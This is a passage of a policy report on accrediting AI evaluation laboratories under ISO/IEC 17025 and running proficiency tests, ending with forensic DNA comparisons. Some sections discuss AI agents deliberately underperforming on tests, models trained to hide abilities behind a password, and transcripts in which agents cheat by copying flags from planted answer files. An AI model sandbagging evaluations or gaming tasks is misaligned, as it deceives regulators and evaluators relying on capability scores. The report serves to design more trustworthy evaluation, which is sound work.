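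| Does the software score correctly? | Two people mark 200 transcripts without seeing the software's marks | The software was wrong on 2 |
| How much does chance affect the score? | Five attempts per task with three open models | Standard error of about 1.4 points |
| Does it matter who sets up the test? | Two engineers rebuild it from the written instructions, six times in all | Standard deviation of 2 points, after allowing for chance |
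| Is the token limit too low? | The laboratory doubles the limit for its strongest model | The score rises by 0.6 points |
| Does the score predict success against a defended network? | None | The laboratory makes no such claim |

An assessor would probably question the fourth row. Six rebuilds give a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could plausibly be about 1 to 5 points. The token-limit result may also not hold for a stronger model that makes better use of long runs.

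The last row matters most to a regulator. The standard requires a method to be fit for its intended use, but the laboratory and its customer usually decide what that use is, and they can make validation easy by choosing a modest one. A claim that the method measures success on these 100 tasks needs little evidence beyond the first five rows, while a claim that it measures the danger to hospitals would need evidence that agents with higher scores do more damage to networks like those of hospitals.

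Kalkar and colleagues argue that a competent evaluator can correctly apply a method that does not support the claim. They point to fields where regulators assess validity directly. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on computer models of reactor accidents includes comparing predictions with experimental data. The cyber laboratory could do something similar by testing eight AI models on its tasks and then on a realistic practice network with defenders. If the rankings agreed, the wider claim would gain some support, but eight models is a small sample, and the next model might fail or succeed for different reasons.

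One response to this problem is to accredit only narrow tests and require every report to state the narrow claim. I think a laboratory can defend a claim like "the agent found the flag in 56% of attempts."

But the law is about realistic hacking, so somebody still has to argue from the narrow claim to the legal one, and the accreditation would not cover that argument.

### Handling the model and keeping records

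Clause 7.4 covers the items that customers send in. A laboratory has to label a water sample, store it properly and note if it arrived in a cracked bottle. The cyber laboratory may receive only an internet address and a password. It can record the version label and the dates, and it can send the same 20 prompts at the start and end of the test to see whether the answers have shifted. A clear shift would suggest that the developer had changed the model, but the lack of one would not rule out a change.

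The rule for damaged samples is useful for AI evaluation. If a customer wants an item tested even though it departs from the specified conditions, the laboratory must add a disclaimer identifying which results this may affect. For example, if a developer offered only a version of a model that refuses hacking requests, the laboratory could test it but would have to warn in its report that the score may understate what the model can do.

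Clause 7.5 requires records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions close to the original. The laboratory would keep the transcripts, the code, the virtual machines and every setting, including those that the model's server applies by default. In the third joint exercise, the list of baseline settings omitted two filters that were applied by default to one model. Even with good records, a laboratory cannot repeat a test on a model that its developer has withdrawn.

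Clause 7.7 requires the laboratory to keep checking that its results are valid. Chemists do this with control samples, and the cyber laboratory could use an open model. If the control model has averaged 32% and its results have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, the laboratory could stop work whenever a score falls outside 27.1% to 36.9%. A fault that lowered the score by 6.5 points, like Singapore's in the 2024 pilot, would push it outside this range about three times in four. The control would miss a fault that affected only other models, such as a parser that could not read one developer's style of answer. The clause also calls for comparisons with other laboratories where suitable ones exist, but there are none for this test.

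### The uncertainty statement

Clause 7.6 requires the laboratory to identify what contributes to the uncertainty of its result, so it first has to decide what it is measuring. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces guidance from February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the particular questions in a test) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider population of similar questions).

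The difference depends on how much results vary from one problem to the next and how much they vary when the same problem is repeated. NIST's guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates the two. In an example drawn from 22 language models, one group averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with their results on the logic problems, the models' results on the table problems varied less across repeats of the same problem but more from one problem to the next.

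For the cyber test, let B be the variance between tasks, W the average variance between attempts at the same task, and S the standard deviation from setting up the test. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the standard uncertainty u is given by

u² = W/(nk) + S² for these particular tasks

u² = B/n + W/(nk) + S² for the wider population of similar tasks

Suppose the agent scores 56%, with B = 0.146, W = 0.100 and S = 0.02. Then u is 2.4 percentage points for the 100 tasks in the test and 4.5 points for the wider population. Laboratories usually double u to get an "expanded uncertainty", which covers about 95% of cases. Here it would be 4.9 points for the 100 tasks and 9.1 points for the wider population.

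The statement in the report could read:

> The agent succeeded in 56% of attempts on task set CY-01, version 3. The expanded uncertainty is 4.9 percentage points (coverage factor 2, about 95% confidence), which includes chance variation between attempts and variation between test set-ups. For similar tasks outside the set, the expanded uncertainty is 9.1 percentage points. Neither uncertainty accounts for deliberate underperformance by the agent or a better harness.

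Unlimited attempts at the same 100 tasks would only lower the second figure from 9.1 to 8.6. To bring it down to 5, the laboratory would need about 740 tasks. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of realistic hacking tasks, but in practice somebody chose them because they were interesting or easy to build.

### The decision rule

A decision rule says how the laboratory takes uncertainty into account when it reports whether an item meets a requirement. Under clause 7.8, a report that makes such a statement must identify the rule. For the law's 50% line, the laboratory could adopt this one:

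> The laboratory reports "at or above the limit" for scores of 54.9% or higher, "below the limit" for scores of 45.1% or lower, and "undetermined" for scores in between.

The margin on each side of the line equals the expanded uncertainty for the 100 tasks. If an agent's true success rate were exactly 50%, the laboratory would wrongly report "below" in only about 2% of tests. However, these margins leave many results undetermined. An agent with a true rate of 47% is below the line, but the laboratory would report "below" only about 22% of the time.

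The agent that scored 56% is over the limit under this rule. But if the law concerns realistic hacking tasks in general, the margins should be 9.1 points, which moves the limits to 40.9% and 59.1% and makes the same agent's result undetermined. Two accredited laboratories that agree on the score and the arithmetic could therefore give a court different answers because they read the law differently.

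The standard requires the laboratory to agree on the decision rule with its customer unless the law or specification already contains one. This is a bad arrangement if the customer is the developer. A developer whose model scores 48% would naturally prefer a rule with no margins, because that would put the model below the limit. A regulator worried about missing a dangerous model might prefer to treat every undetermined result as over the limit. The law should set the rule, because choosing one means deciding who should bear the risk of a mistake.

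### Methods that expire

The Malaysian laboratory's schedule is valid from January 2026 to January 2031. A hacking test for AI agents is unlikely to remain useful that long. If scores rose by 5 points a month and an agent scored 30% when the laboratory applied, its successor would score 90% a year later, near the top of the range. Standards take even longer to write. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international overview of AI system testing, took more than five years, with the work led by ETRI, a South Korean research institute.

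Accreditation bodies already offer a partial solution called a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory add or modify methods within agreed limits without waiting for approval each time. Assessors later check how the laboratory validated the changes. The cyber laboratory's scope entry might cover "in-house methods for flag-finding tasks in simulated networks". The laboratory could then retire easy tasks, write harder ones and raise the token limit under the same accreditation.

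A flexible scope suits an experienced laboratory best, because the assessors trust its ability to validate new methods. It also leaves the law's fixed threshold unchanged. If an agent scores 50% on version 3 and 35% on the harder version 4, a developer could escape the restriction only because the laboratory improved its test. The laboratory could run both versions on the same agents and find the score on version 4 that corresponds to 50% on version 3. Someone with legal authority would then have to adopt the new figure.

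### Standards for other kinds of work

Lawmakers want evaluators to do more than run tests. Cofrac lists separate standards for several related activities, so an evaluator that does more than one may need multiple accreditations.

| Standard | Who it is for | AI work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Measuring what one version of a model can do |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining whether a developer's safeguards match its safety plan |
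| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Deciding whether a model meets a published standard, and withdrawing the certificate if it stops doing so |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | Checking a claim that a developer has already made, such as a score in a system card |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Auditing how a company assigns responsibility for AI risks and manages them |

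Inspection is probably the closest match for much of what people call an AI audit. Inspection bodies examine products, processes, services or installations against defined requirements, as ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) explains. Inspection relies more on expert judgement than laboratory testing does, so it suits interviews and documents better than numerical thresholds. The inspection standard is also more up to date, with a new edition published in March 2026, according to ANSI's *2026 Revision of ISO/IEC 17020*.

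Product certification needs an agreed standard for the product, with criteria for passing, and advanced AI models do not have one. Certifiers would also struggle to keep up with models that change every few weeks.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a system for designating IVOs could draw on ISO/IEC 42006 and on ISO/IEC 42005, which covers AI system impact assessment. Neither suits capability testing well, and ISO/IEC 17025 is a more natural starting point for it.

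### What accreditors have already done

Some accredited AI testing already exists. A research institute at Dong-Eui University in Busan added ISO/IEC TS 4213, a standard for evaluating machine-learning performance, to the scope of its KOLAS accreditation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*. It was the first in southeastern Korea to do so, which suggests that laboratories elsewhere in the country had already done it. TS 4213 covers classification, such as sorting X-rays into healthy and diseased, which is much easier to score than an agent's attempt to take over a network.

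Accreditors have also approved organisations for other kinds of AI work. In the United States, ANAB (2025) expanded the ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation of NVIDIA's AI Systems Inspection Lab to cover industrial, robotic and agricultural technologies. NVIDIA is a major supplier of AI hardware, so an inspection body evidently does not have to be outside the industry to be accredited. After a pilot, UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, gave BSI its first accreditation for certifying AI management systems.

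Several testing programmes in Asia have some of what accreditation would require, but it is not clear that they are accredited. China has had a national standard for testing large models since February 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025), which includes measures of how well they understand and generate content. CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform* reports that a Chinese laboratory issued a certificate for the capabilities of a car website's model, but does not mention accreditation for the test.

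Taiwan's AI evaluation centre separates the laboratory that runs the tests from the body that reviews the reports and issues certificates. It plans to obtain national accreditation within two years, according to Meishi Journal's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* (2026). The article is unsigned and not very reliable, since it describes GPT-5, which came out in 2025, as a leading model in tests from 2024.

No accreditation body appears to have announced a scope for testing what language-model agents can do. Germany's DAkkS, France's Cofrac, China's CNAS and the American programmes A2LA and NVLAP all accredit laboratories in many fields, so one of them could have granted a narrow scope without publicising it.

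ISO/IEC 17025 supplies general criteria for accrediting AI evaluators, accreditation bodies are established institutions, and the laboratory in Busan has been through the accreditation process for an AI test. Kalkar and colleagues' statement that "neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist" is therefore too strong if read literally. But they were discussing qualifications for individual evaluators, for which it seems about right. It is also close to true for tests of dangerous capabilities, which lack agreed methods, reference procedures and a supply of qualified assessors.

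NIST's guidance has not yet filled the gap. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST said that consistent ones were "only beginning to emerge". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST sought comments in August on another draft, a framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. Customised tests may be more relevant to each organisation, but they make it harder for an accreditor to hold everyone to the same method.

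### Whether accreditation is premature

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways to improve the quality of firms that check AI systems: qualifications for individuals, certification of the firms' processes, and accreditation of the firms. The government chose to start with qualifications because it thought the market was not yet mature enough for certification or accreditation. A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, has since taken on the work, according to techUK's *One year on*.

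The government's main worry about certifying processes, which applies equally to accreditation, is that best practice is still emerging and an official mark could suggest a consensus that does not exist. The government also warned that certification is slow to change and can be too expensive for small firms. The chief difficulty for accreditation itself is that the underlying technical standards are few and narrow, as ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* notes.

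These are good reasons not to accredit firms as AI evaluators in general. They are weaker reasons not to accredit a laboratory for one well-defined test, since ISO/IEC 17025 allows in-house methods if the laboratory validates them. Many benefits of accreditation also don't depend on settled science. For example, routine checks of software and equipment are meant to catch ordinary laboratory faults like Singapore's scoring error and the broken virtual machines in the third joint exercise.

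Finding assessors may be harder than writing the criteria. In 2025 IAS devoted an issue of *The International Journal of Conformity Assessment* to AI. Most of its articles on AI were about using it in laboratories and inspections, but one tested four AI models with a 40-question exam on ISO/IEC 17025. With so few questions, a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 6 points.

Accreditation that covers 100 tasks in a simulated network gives officials a better-documented score, and little reason for false confidence if they understand that scope. If they see only the accreditation mark, they may trust the laboratory's views on matters that no assessor examined. Kalkar and colleagues propose introducing requirements in stages, starting with expertise and quality management and adding validated methods as they become available. Evaluators could then adopt the useful parts of ISO/IEC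 17025 now. If a law required accreditation for every capability test today, there might be no laboratory eligible to do the work.

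## How a proficiency test for AI evaluators would work

Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories are expected to compare their results with those of other laboratories where a suitable comparison exists. A proficiency test scores each laboratory against an assigned value, which is taken as correct, and a limit on error that the organiser sets beforehand. It can therefore reveal an error that the laboratory has no reason to suspect. The International Network's joint exercises did not score the institutes.

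### An ordinary round

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 17043, sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of providers, the organisations that run proficiency tests. A provider may not contract out the design of the scheme, the evaluation of participants or the approval of reports. A separate standard, ISO 13528, covers the statistics. ISO (2015) describes the methods in detail, and its replacement, ISO (2022), has the same headings for setting criteria and calculating scores.

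Suppose a provider wants to know how well laboratories measure sulfur in diesel. It mixes a weighed amount of a sulfur compound into sulfur-free fuel to make a batch with 10 parts per million, and fills the bottles. It measures several bottles to check that they all contain the same fuel (homogeneity) and that the sulfur content will not drift during the round (stability). It then sends out the bottles and tells the laboratories to treat them like any customer's sample. When the results come back, the provider scores each one:

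z = (result − assigned value) / σ_pt

Here σ_pt is the "standard deviation for proficiency assessment", the scatter the provider will accept among competent laboratories. At 10 parts per million, the sulfur method's reproducibility limit is about 1.6, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.57. A laboratory that reports 10.8 gets a z-score of 1.4, one that reports 11.3 gets 2.3, and one that reports 12 gets 3.5.

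A z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score beyond ±2 is a warning, and a score of ±3 or beyond is an "action signal", which means that the laboratory should look for a fault. If σ_pt matches the real scatter, about 5% of results from competent laboratories will fall outside ±2 by chance, but only 0.3% will fall outside ±3. In a round with eight competent laboratories, there is roughly a 31% chance that at least one gets a warning, so a regulator shouldn't treat a single warning as a failure.

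The assigned value can come from five sources: a known recipe (as with the diesel), a certified reference material, one laboratory using a reference method, a group of expert laboratories, or the participants' own results. A value from the participants, called a consensus value, is inexpensive but depends on the laboratories the provider is assessing.

Suppose the three institutes in the 2024 pilot had known in advance that Llama 3.1 should score about 96% on GSM8K, and had set σ_pt at 2 points. Singapore's first score of 89.9% would have had a z-score of about −3 and triggered an investigation. Calculated from the average and spread of the institutes' own scores, its z-score was only −1.1.

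### What accreditors require

Accreditation bodies coordinate through the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). The current version of its policy on comparisons, ILAC-P9 (ILAC, 2024), requires every laboratory to have a plan for taking part in proficiency tests or other interlaboratory comparisons. Before granting accreditation, the accreditation body must check that the plan adequately represents the laboratory's scope. A laboratory must participate if a comparison is available and appropriate and its risk assessment shows a need for it. After a poor result, the accreditation body must check that the laboratory promptly corrected the problem.

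The lack of a proficiency test for AI does not rule out accreditation, but an AI evaluator would have to rely on the policy's provision for fields without a suitable scheme. This provision lets a laboratory use another approach that it can justify, and the accreditation body must verify that the approach ensures valid results. ILAC suggests counting a scheme as available only if a competent provider already offers it, and recognises that some sectors have very few laboratories.

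The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements & Guidance* (2023), written under the previous version of the policy, shows how one accreditor applies it. Where a proficiency test exists, a laboratory must pass it at least once before the Council adds the method to the laboratory's scope of accreditation. Where none exists, the laboratory must keep evidence that it has searched for one, for example by asking providers and other laboratories, and must record when it will search again. In the meantime, it can run blind tests in-house, in which the analyst does not know the right answer. A laboratory that repeatedly fails proficiency tests can lose some or all of its accreditation.

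The imaginary cyber laboratory could run such a blind test by having a manager submit its control model under a customer's name. This would show whether the engineers get the laboratory's usual score for that model, but not whether the usual score is right.

The Canadian rules also require a laboratory to have every measurement technique evaluated each year. An AI evaluator may rewrite its harness every few weeks, so an annual test could easily miss a fault that affected months of reports. ILAC's factors for judging risk, which include staff turnover, the stability of the technique and how people use the results, all suggest that AI evaluators should be tested more often.

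### What to send the laboratories

ISO's definition of a proficiency-test item covers data sets and "other information" as well as physical samples, so an item could be an AI model or a record of what a model did. The best item depends on which of an evaluator's skills the provider wants to test.

| Item | Skill tested | Where the assigned value could come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
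| Frozen open-weight model with fixed tasks | Running a test correctly | Expert laboratories that run it many times | Doesn't test elicitation if everyone uses the same prompts |
| Model trained to have a known ability and to hide it | Eliciting ability | The model's score when the provider unlocks it | Artificial hiding may be easier to undo than the natural kind |
| Fixed set of transcripts | Grading | Events that the provider planted or recorded, or an expert panel | Clear-cut cases are easier than real ones |

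A laboratory could do well on one item and badly on another. For example, it may have excellent software but write poor prompts, or write good prompts but misread transcripts. A scheme should report the three results separately, because an average could hide a serious weakness.

### A round with a frozen model

A hacking round would use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so that every laboratory could run its own copy. The provider would send out the model, 100 tasks with their virtual machines, and a written protocol that fixes the prompts, tools, token limit and scoring rule. Each laboratory would write its own software from the protocol. If the provider also supplied finished code, every laboratory would reproduce any bugs in that code, and the results would be little evidence of their ability to build a test.

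Checking that the items are identical is easier than it is for diesel. The provider can publish a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes, so each laboratory can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare it with the published one. Stability needs more care, because a task that downloads something from the internet can stop working during the round. The provider should put everything the tasks need into the package and run the whole test again at the end of the round.

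Four non-participating expert laboratories could set the assigned value by each building the test and making 20 attempts at every task. With the variances from the imaginary cyber laboratory's validation file, each expert result would have a standard uncertainty of about 2.1 points, nearly all of it from differences in set-up. The average of the four would have a standard uncertainty of 2.1/√4, or about 1.1 points. Suppose that average is 42%.

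The provider must also choose σ_pt. ISO allows the provider to divide the largest error users of the results could tolerate by 3, the limit for an action signal. If a regulator decides that a score off by 12 points would be useless, σ_pt is 4. The uncertainty of the assigned value can be ignored if it is less than 0.3σ_pt, which is 1.2 points here, so an uncertainty of 1.1 points just passes.

ISO 13528 also has a score that takes account of the uncertainty that the laboratory itself claims, called the zeta score:

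ζ = (result − assigned value) / √(u_lab² + u_assigned²)

where the two u terms are the standard uncertainties of the laboratory's result and of the assigned value. The table shows three invented laboratories, each claiming an uncertainty of 2.4 points.

| Laboratory | Score | z | ζ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 0.5 | 0.8 | Acceptable |
| B | 35.5% | −1.6 | −2.5 | Close enough for the regulator, but the claimed uncertainty may be too small |
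| C | 28% | −3.5 | −5.3 | Must investigate |

Laboratory B's score is 6.5 points too low, the same as the gap between the US and Singapore in the pilot. Its z-score does not flag this error, but its zeta score does, because an error that size is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty the laboratory claims. A scheme for AI evaluators should calculate both scores.

Laboratory C would compare its logs with the provider's, correct the fault and run the test again. It would still have an exact copy of the item, whereas a fuel laboratory may have used up its sample by then. The rerun would only show that C had fixed this fault, so the provider should use a different model in the next round.

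Under ISO/IEC 17043, the participants' identities are confidential unless they or the customer waive confidentiality. This encourages laboratories to take part, but a regulator choosing between evaluators would want to know which laboratory produced which results. The regulator could require a waiver before relying on a laboratory's results.

Choosing the provider is also awkward. A national measurement institute has the right experience, but NIST, for example, houses the US government's AI testing institute, which would be an obvious participant. European accreditors have faced a similar problem in small comparisons organised by one of the participants. In its *Guidelines for the assessment of the appropriateness of small interlaboratory comparisons* (2026), EA, the association of European accreditation bodies, prefers that different people run the comparison and make the measurements, and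 advises the organiser to keep the assigned value from those making the measurements.

### A hidden ability with a known size

A proficiency test that fixes the prompts cannot measure how well a laboratory elicits a model's capabilities. To measure this, the test provider needs a model that can do more than it first appears to, and must know how much more it can do.

The provider could invent a network device with 100 secret commands and write one task for each. It would first check that an ordinary open-weight model can't solve any of the tasks. It would then teach the model 60 of the commands and train it to act as if it knew none of them unless the prompt contains a password. Because the device is invented, nobody has to distribute a model with new dangerous skills.

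This resembles the diesel recipe, in which the provider adds a known amount to a base that contains none. Training is less exact than weighing, though. The model may fail to learn some commands or guess others, so the provider should measure its score with the password and use that score, for example 57%, as the assigned value. The participants receive the model and the tasks but not the password, and they can use any prompts, tools and further training they would normally use.

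With σ_pt at 8 points, a laboratory that reached only 29% would have missed about half of what the model could do, and its z-score would be −3.5. If a laboratory scored well above 57%, the provider should check whether the password had leaked or the tasks had another solution, but should not count the score against the laboratory, because a model cannot perform beyond its ability.

This approach has a known problem in chemistry, where ISO warns that a pure substance added to a natural material is often easier to extract than the same substance occurring there naturally. A laboratory that recovers 95% of the added substance may recover much less from a real sample. Similarly, a little extra training might undo a password lock but not the behaviour of a model that had learned by itself to underperform in tests.

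A provider of chemical samples can check whether a test sample behaves like a routine one. A similar check is much harder for hidden abilities, because nobody knows what a real model that may be underperforming can actually do. A pass would therefore show only that the laboratory can defeat the kind of lock used in the test. Using several kinds would broaden the evidence, but it would still be unclear whether the laboratory could defeat a kind the provider had not thought of.

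The scheme also has to match the laboratory's usual access. A laboratory that normally sends requests to a model over the internet cannot train it further, and might fail for that reason. The provider could offer one version of the round with training access and one without, each with its own σ_pt, and state in the report which version the laboratory took.

### Transcripts with planted faults

Grading is the simplest skill to test. The files to be graded don't change, they cost little to send, and a laboratory needs no expensive hardware to read them. ISO's statistical methods also apply to expert judgements, provided that the experts report them in a form that can be compared objectively with a reference value or a consensus (ISO, 2022).

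For example, a provider could collect 200 transcripts of agents attempting hacking tasks. In 40 of them, the agent found an answer file that the provider had left in the virtual machine and copied the flag from it. The provider can identify these cases from the machine's records, so it does not need a panel's opinion. Each laboratory marks every transcript as honest or cheating, using its usual combination of people and judge models.

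The test should report two error rates, one for missed cheating and one for false accusations. It should not report a z-score for the total number of passes, because two graders can pass the same number of runs while disagreeing about many of them, as happened in Japan's part of the third joint exercise.

Even 40 planted cases give only a rough estimate of a laboratory's miss rate. A laboratory that missed 8 would have an estimated miss rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 36%.

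Ambiguous cases need particular attention because graders in the joint exercises disagreed about partial refusals and about runs in which the agent never reached the dangerous step. A provider could ask an expert panel to decide such cases and drop those on which the panel splits. Dropping them makes the scoring fairer but the test easier than real grading. I think the provider should keep some of these split cases, unscored, and publish how the laboratories' answers varied, so that a regulator could see where the grading rules need work.

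### Too few laboratories for a consensus

Expert laboratories and specially trained models cost money, so a new scheme might be tempted to use the participants' average. Its uncertainty depends on how many participants there are. For the usual kinds of robust average, which limit the influence of extreme results, ISO gives the estimate

u = 1.25 × s/√p

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the results and p is the number of laboratories. With 8 laboratories and a spread of 5 points, u is 2.2 points. To ignore that uncertainty under the 0.3 rule, the provider would need a σ_pt of at least 7.4 points.

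A σ_pt of 7.4 makes the test very lenient. A laboratory would get a warning only if its score were off by about 15 points, and an action signal only at about 22. A fault as large as Singapore's would produce a z-score of −0.9. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks, but a laboratory with a faulty harness reports 46%. If the legal threshold were 50%, the error would wrongly place the model below it, yet the laboratory's z-score would be −1.9, which is acceptable.

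To guard against this, ISO 13528 recommends that the provider cap σ_pt so that results unfit for their purpose still produce an action signal. If the regulator can't use scores that are off by 12 points, the cap is 4 points, and a consensus of eight laboratories is then too uncertain for ordinary z-scores.

The provider could switch to an adjusted score, z′ (z-prime), which replaces σ_pt in the formula with √(σ_pt² + u²). With σ_pt at 4 and u at 2.2, that comes to 4.6, so the action signal starts at about 14 points. That threshold is lower than 22 points, but still too high to catch many ordinary faults.

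Recruiting more laboratories would also work in principle. With a spread of 5 points, a σ_pt of 4 requires 28 participants. Freedman estimated that there are only a few dozen outside evaluators in the world, and many of them do not test hacking. Adding more models to the round would have limited benefit. If a laboratory's harness makes every model look 5 points worse, it will shift the consensus by about the same amount for each model, so the error will not average out across models.

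EA advises against scoring participants from their own average and spread when there are seven or fewer. The advice goes back to a report on chemical laboratories that was originally meant for schemes with fewer than 20, so eight AI laboratories are hardly in the clear. EA describes three situations:

- If there is an independent value traceable to a recognised reference, the organiser can score everyone in the normal way.
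- If there is only weaker outside information, such as results from an earlier comparison or from more expert participants, scoring may be reasonable after an assessment of the risks.
- If there is no reliable value, any scores are for information only, but the laboratories can still learn from their differences.

The International Network's joint exercises fit the third description. A round with a frozen model and four expert laboratories would probably fit the second, because no chain of calibrations links a hacking score to a recognised unit.

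Experts who set the assigned value would come from the same small field as the participants. If four laboratories help to set the value, the scheme has four fewer participants, and nobody has tested the experts themselves. Each laboratory could instead help to set the value in some rounds and be scored in others.

### When most laboratories make the same mistake

Adding participants would not make the consensus more accurate if they shared an error. Suppose seven of eight laboratories use popular scoring software that misses correct answers in one format. The model's correct score is 50%, but those seven report about 40%. The eighth, which wrote its own software, reports 50%. The consensus would be close to 40%. With σ_pt at 3.3 points, the laboratory with the right answer would get a z-score of about 3 and have to investigate its own result.

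The usual statistics would not reveal the problem, since seven similar results make the consensus look very precise. According to ISO, one limitation of consensus values is that their stated uncertainty does not include bias from faulty methods in general use. The standard remedy is to compare the consensus with an independent value and investigate any difference greater than twice its standard uncertainty. For an AI scheme, the provider could work through a sample of the transcripts by hand, or include a few tasks for which it knows the model's exact output.

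A consensus value is especially unsuitable for testing elicitation. If seven laboratories elicit a score of 30% from a model and an eighth elicits 55% by honest means, the model can score at least 55%. Scoring the eighth laboratory against the others would penalise the best result in the round, and might encourage laboratories to stop trying for higher scores once they reached a typical one.

### Changing models, leaks, copying and extra effort

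Using an open-weight model avoids the risk that a developer changes a hosted model during the round. But many evaluators normally test models over the internet, where rate limits, hidden settings and dropped connections can affect the score. The test provider could host the frozen model on its own server and let participants access it as they would a commercial one. It could then check that the model stayed the same and use its logs to see whether a laboratory had connection problems.

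Items will leak if the provider reuses them. A participant might also recognise a well-known open-weight model and look up its published scores. Participants can recognise certified reference materials in the same way, and ISO advises providers to conceal the materials' identity. The provider of an AI proficiency test could train the model slightly further, so that the published scores no longer applied, and measure it again. The provider should also write new tasks for each round and release them for practice afterwards. New tasks cost more and make rounds harder to compare, so the provider would need to repeat a few secret tasks in every round.

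Laboratories may copy a successful participant's harness. Sharing good software improves everyone's tests, so this isn't necessarily cheating, but their results are then no longer independent. If eight laboratories use only three different harnesses, and most of the variation comes from the harness, the consensus is little more reliable than one from three independent results. With a spread of 5 points, its uncertainty would be about 3.6 points instead of 2.2. The provider should ask participants where their code came from and report the results for each harness.

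Copying another laboratory's answers is a more serious problem. The provider could send out two versions of the model with different assigned values, without telling participants which version they have. A laboratory that copied another's score would then often report the value for the version it did not receive.

Laboratories also tend to try harder when they know they are being tested. An evaluator might assign its best engineer to a proficiency test for three weeks, when a developer's model normally gets five days from whoever is free. ISO/IEC 17043 requires providers to tell participants to treat the item as routine work, but participants can easily ignore that instruction. Accreditation assessors could compare the hours and computing power a laboratory used for the test with what it uses for ordinary jobs.

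A better remedy is to hide the test completely. In AI evaluation this would require a developer to submit the provider's model as if it were its own. Evaluators deal with few developers and know a lot about their products, so they might well notice the substitution. The developer would also learn which evaluators had missed a hidden ability, and could use this when choosing whom to hire.

### Blind tests of individual evaluators

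Hidden tests are more practical for individual staff. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests in which experienced evaluators show that they can design evaluations, apply methods, interpret results and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. They model the tests on forensic science, where laboratories already test their practitioners this way. Where feasible, the organisers would mix the tests into routine work so that evaluators could not tell them from real cases. An accredited body would run the tests in line with ISO/IEC 17043, which allows individuals as well as organisations to take part.

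A proficiency test could also check whether evaluators recognise weak evidence, which is unusual to test but valuable. For example, it could give the evaluator UK AISI's results for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview and ask which is better at hacking. The correct answer is that ten runs of each are too few to tell. An evaluator who confidently names the later checkpoint has made a mistake that checking the software would not reveal.

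Transcript review is well suited to hidden cases. If a reviewer reads 2,000 transcripts a year and one in 50 is planted, the laboratory gets 40 hidden cases. Suppose the reviewer misses 2 out of 40 cases in an announced test and 8 out of 40 in the hidden one. The announced test would suggest a miss rate of 5%, while the rate in everyday work might be nearer 20%. The laboratory would have to remove the planted transcripts before calculating a real model's score. The planted transcripts would also have to resemble that model's work, or reviewers would soon learn to spot them.

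Kalkar and colleagues want an evaluation organisation's designation to depend partly on whether its staff hold current certification. But tests of individuals can't replace tests of the laboratory. The third joint exercise had faulty virtual machines and missing files, problems that could make even a team of excellent evaluators fail. Conversely, a laboratory might pass a round because one skilled engineer did all the work, and that engineer might leave the following month.

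Kalkar and colleagues list proficiency testing among the institutions for establishing evaluators' competence that do not yet exist, although they may have missed a small or private pilot. A round of transcript grading would be the easiest way to start, because it needs no access to a developer's unreleased models and the test provider can know many of the answers in advance.

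## What accreditation has achieved in forensic science and IT security

No AI evaluator appears to have taken a full proficiency test yet, so evidence on what accreditation achieves must come from other fields. Forensic laboratories have been accredited for decades, and courts routinely rely on their results. Laboratories that test the security of IT products are also accredited, and the government reviews each of their reports as well.

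### The same DNA data in dozens of laboratories

A DNA mixture contains DNA from two or more people, for example on a gun that several people have handled. The laboratory examines a dozen or more places (loci) on the genome. Each person has two variants (alleles) at each locus, so a two-person mixture can show up to four. The analyst has to decide which alleles came from the same person, which signals are artefacts and whether any alleles are missing.

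*NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* (2018) reports two comparisons of how laboratories interpret DNA mixtures. Participants received electronic data files instead of biological samples, so differences between their results came from interpretation. In 2005, 69 laboratories returned results on four two-person mixtures from fictional sexual assaults. In 2013, 108 American and Canadian laboratories returned results on five cases with up to four contributors, and compared the mixtures with the profiles of named suspects.

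Almost all the laboratories worked out the attacker's profile correctly from easy mixtures, in which he had left most of the DNA and few alleles overlapped. They disagreed far more when he had left the smaller share. Seven laboratories used the same data from one such case to calculate how rare the evidence was, and their answers ranged from about 1 in 435,000 to 1 in 1.2 quadrillion (1.2 × 10¹⁵). Six of the seven were reported to be accredited, including the two with the most extreme answers.

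Much of a gap like this can come from the choice of statistic. Suppose a locus shows four alleles with population frequencies of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The combined probability of inclusion (CPI) is the chance that a random person has only alleles seen in the mixture, (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.25. An analyst who can tell that the attacker has the first two alleles instead calculates the frequency of that pair, 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different probabilities, and over 13 such loci the first gives 1 in 67 million and the second gives 1 in 1.5 quintillion.

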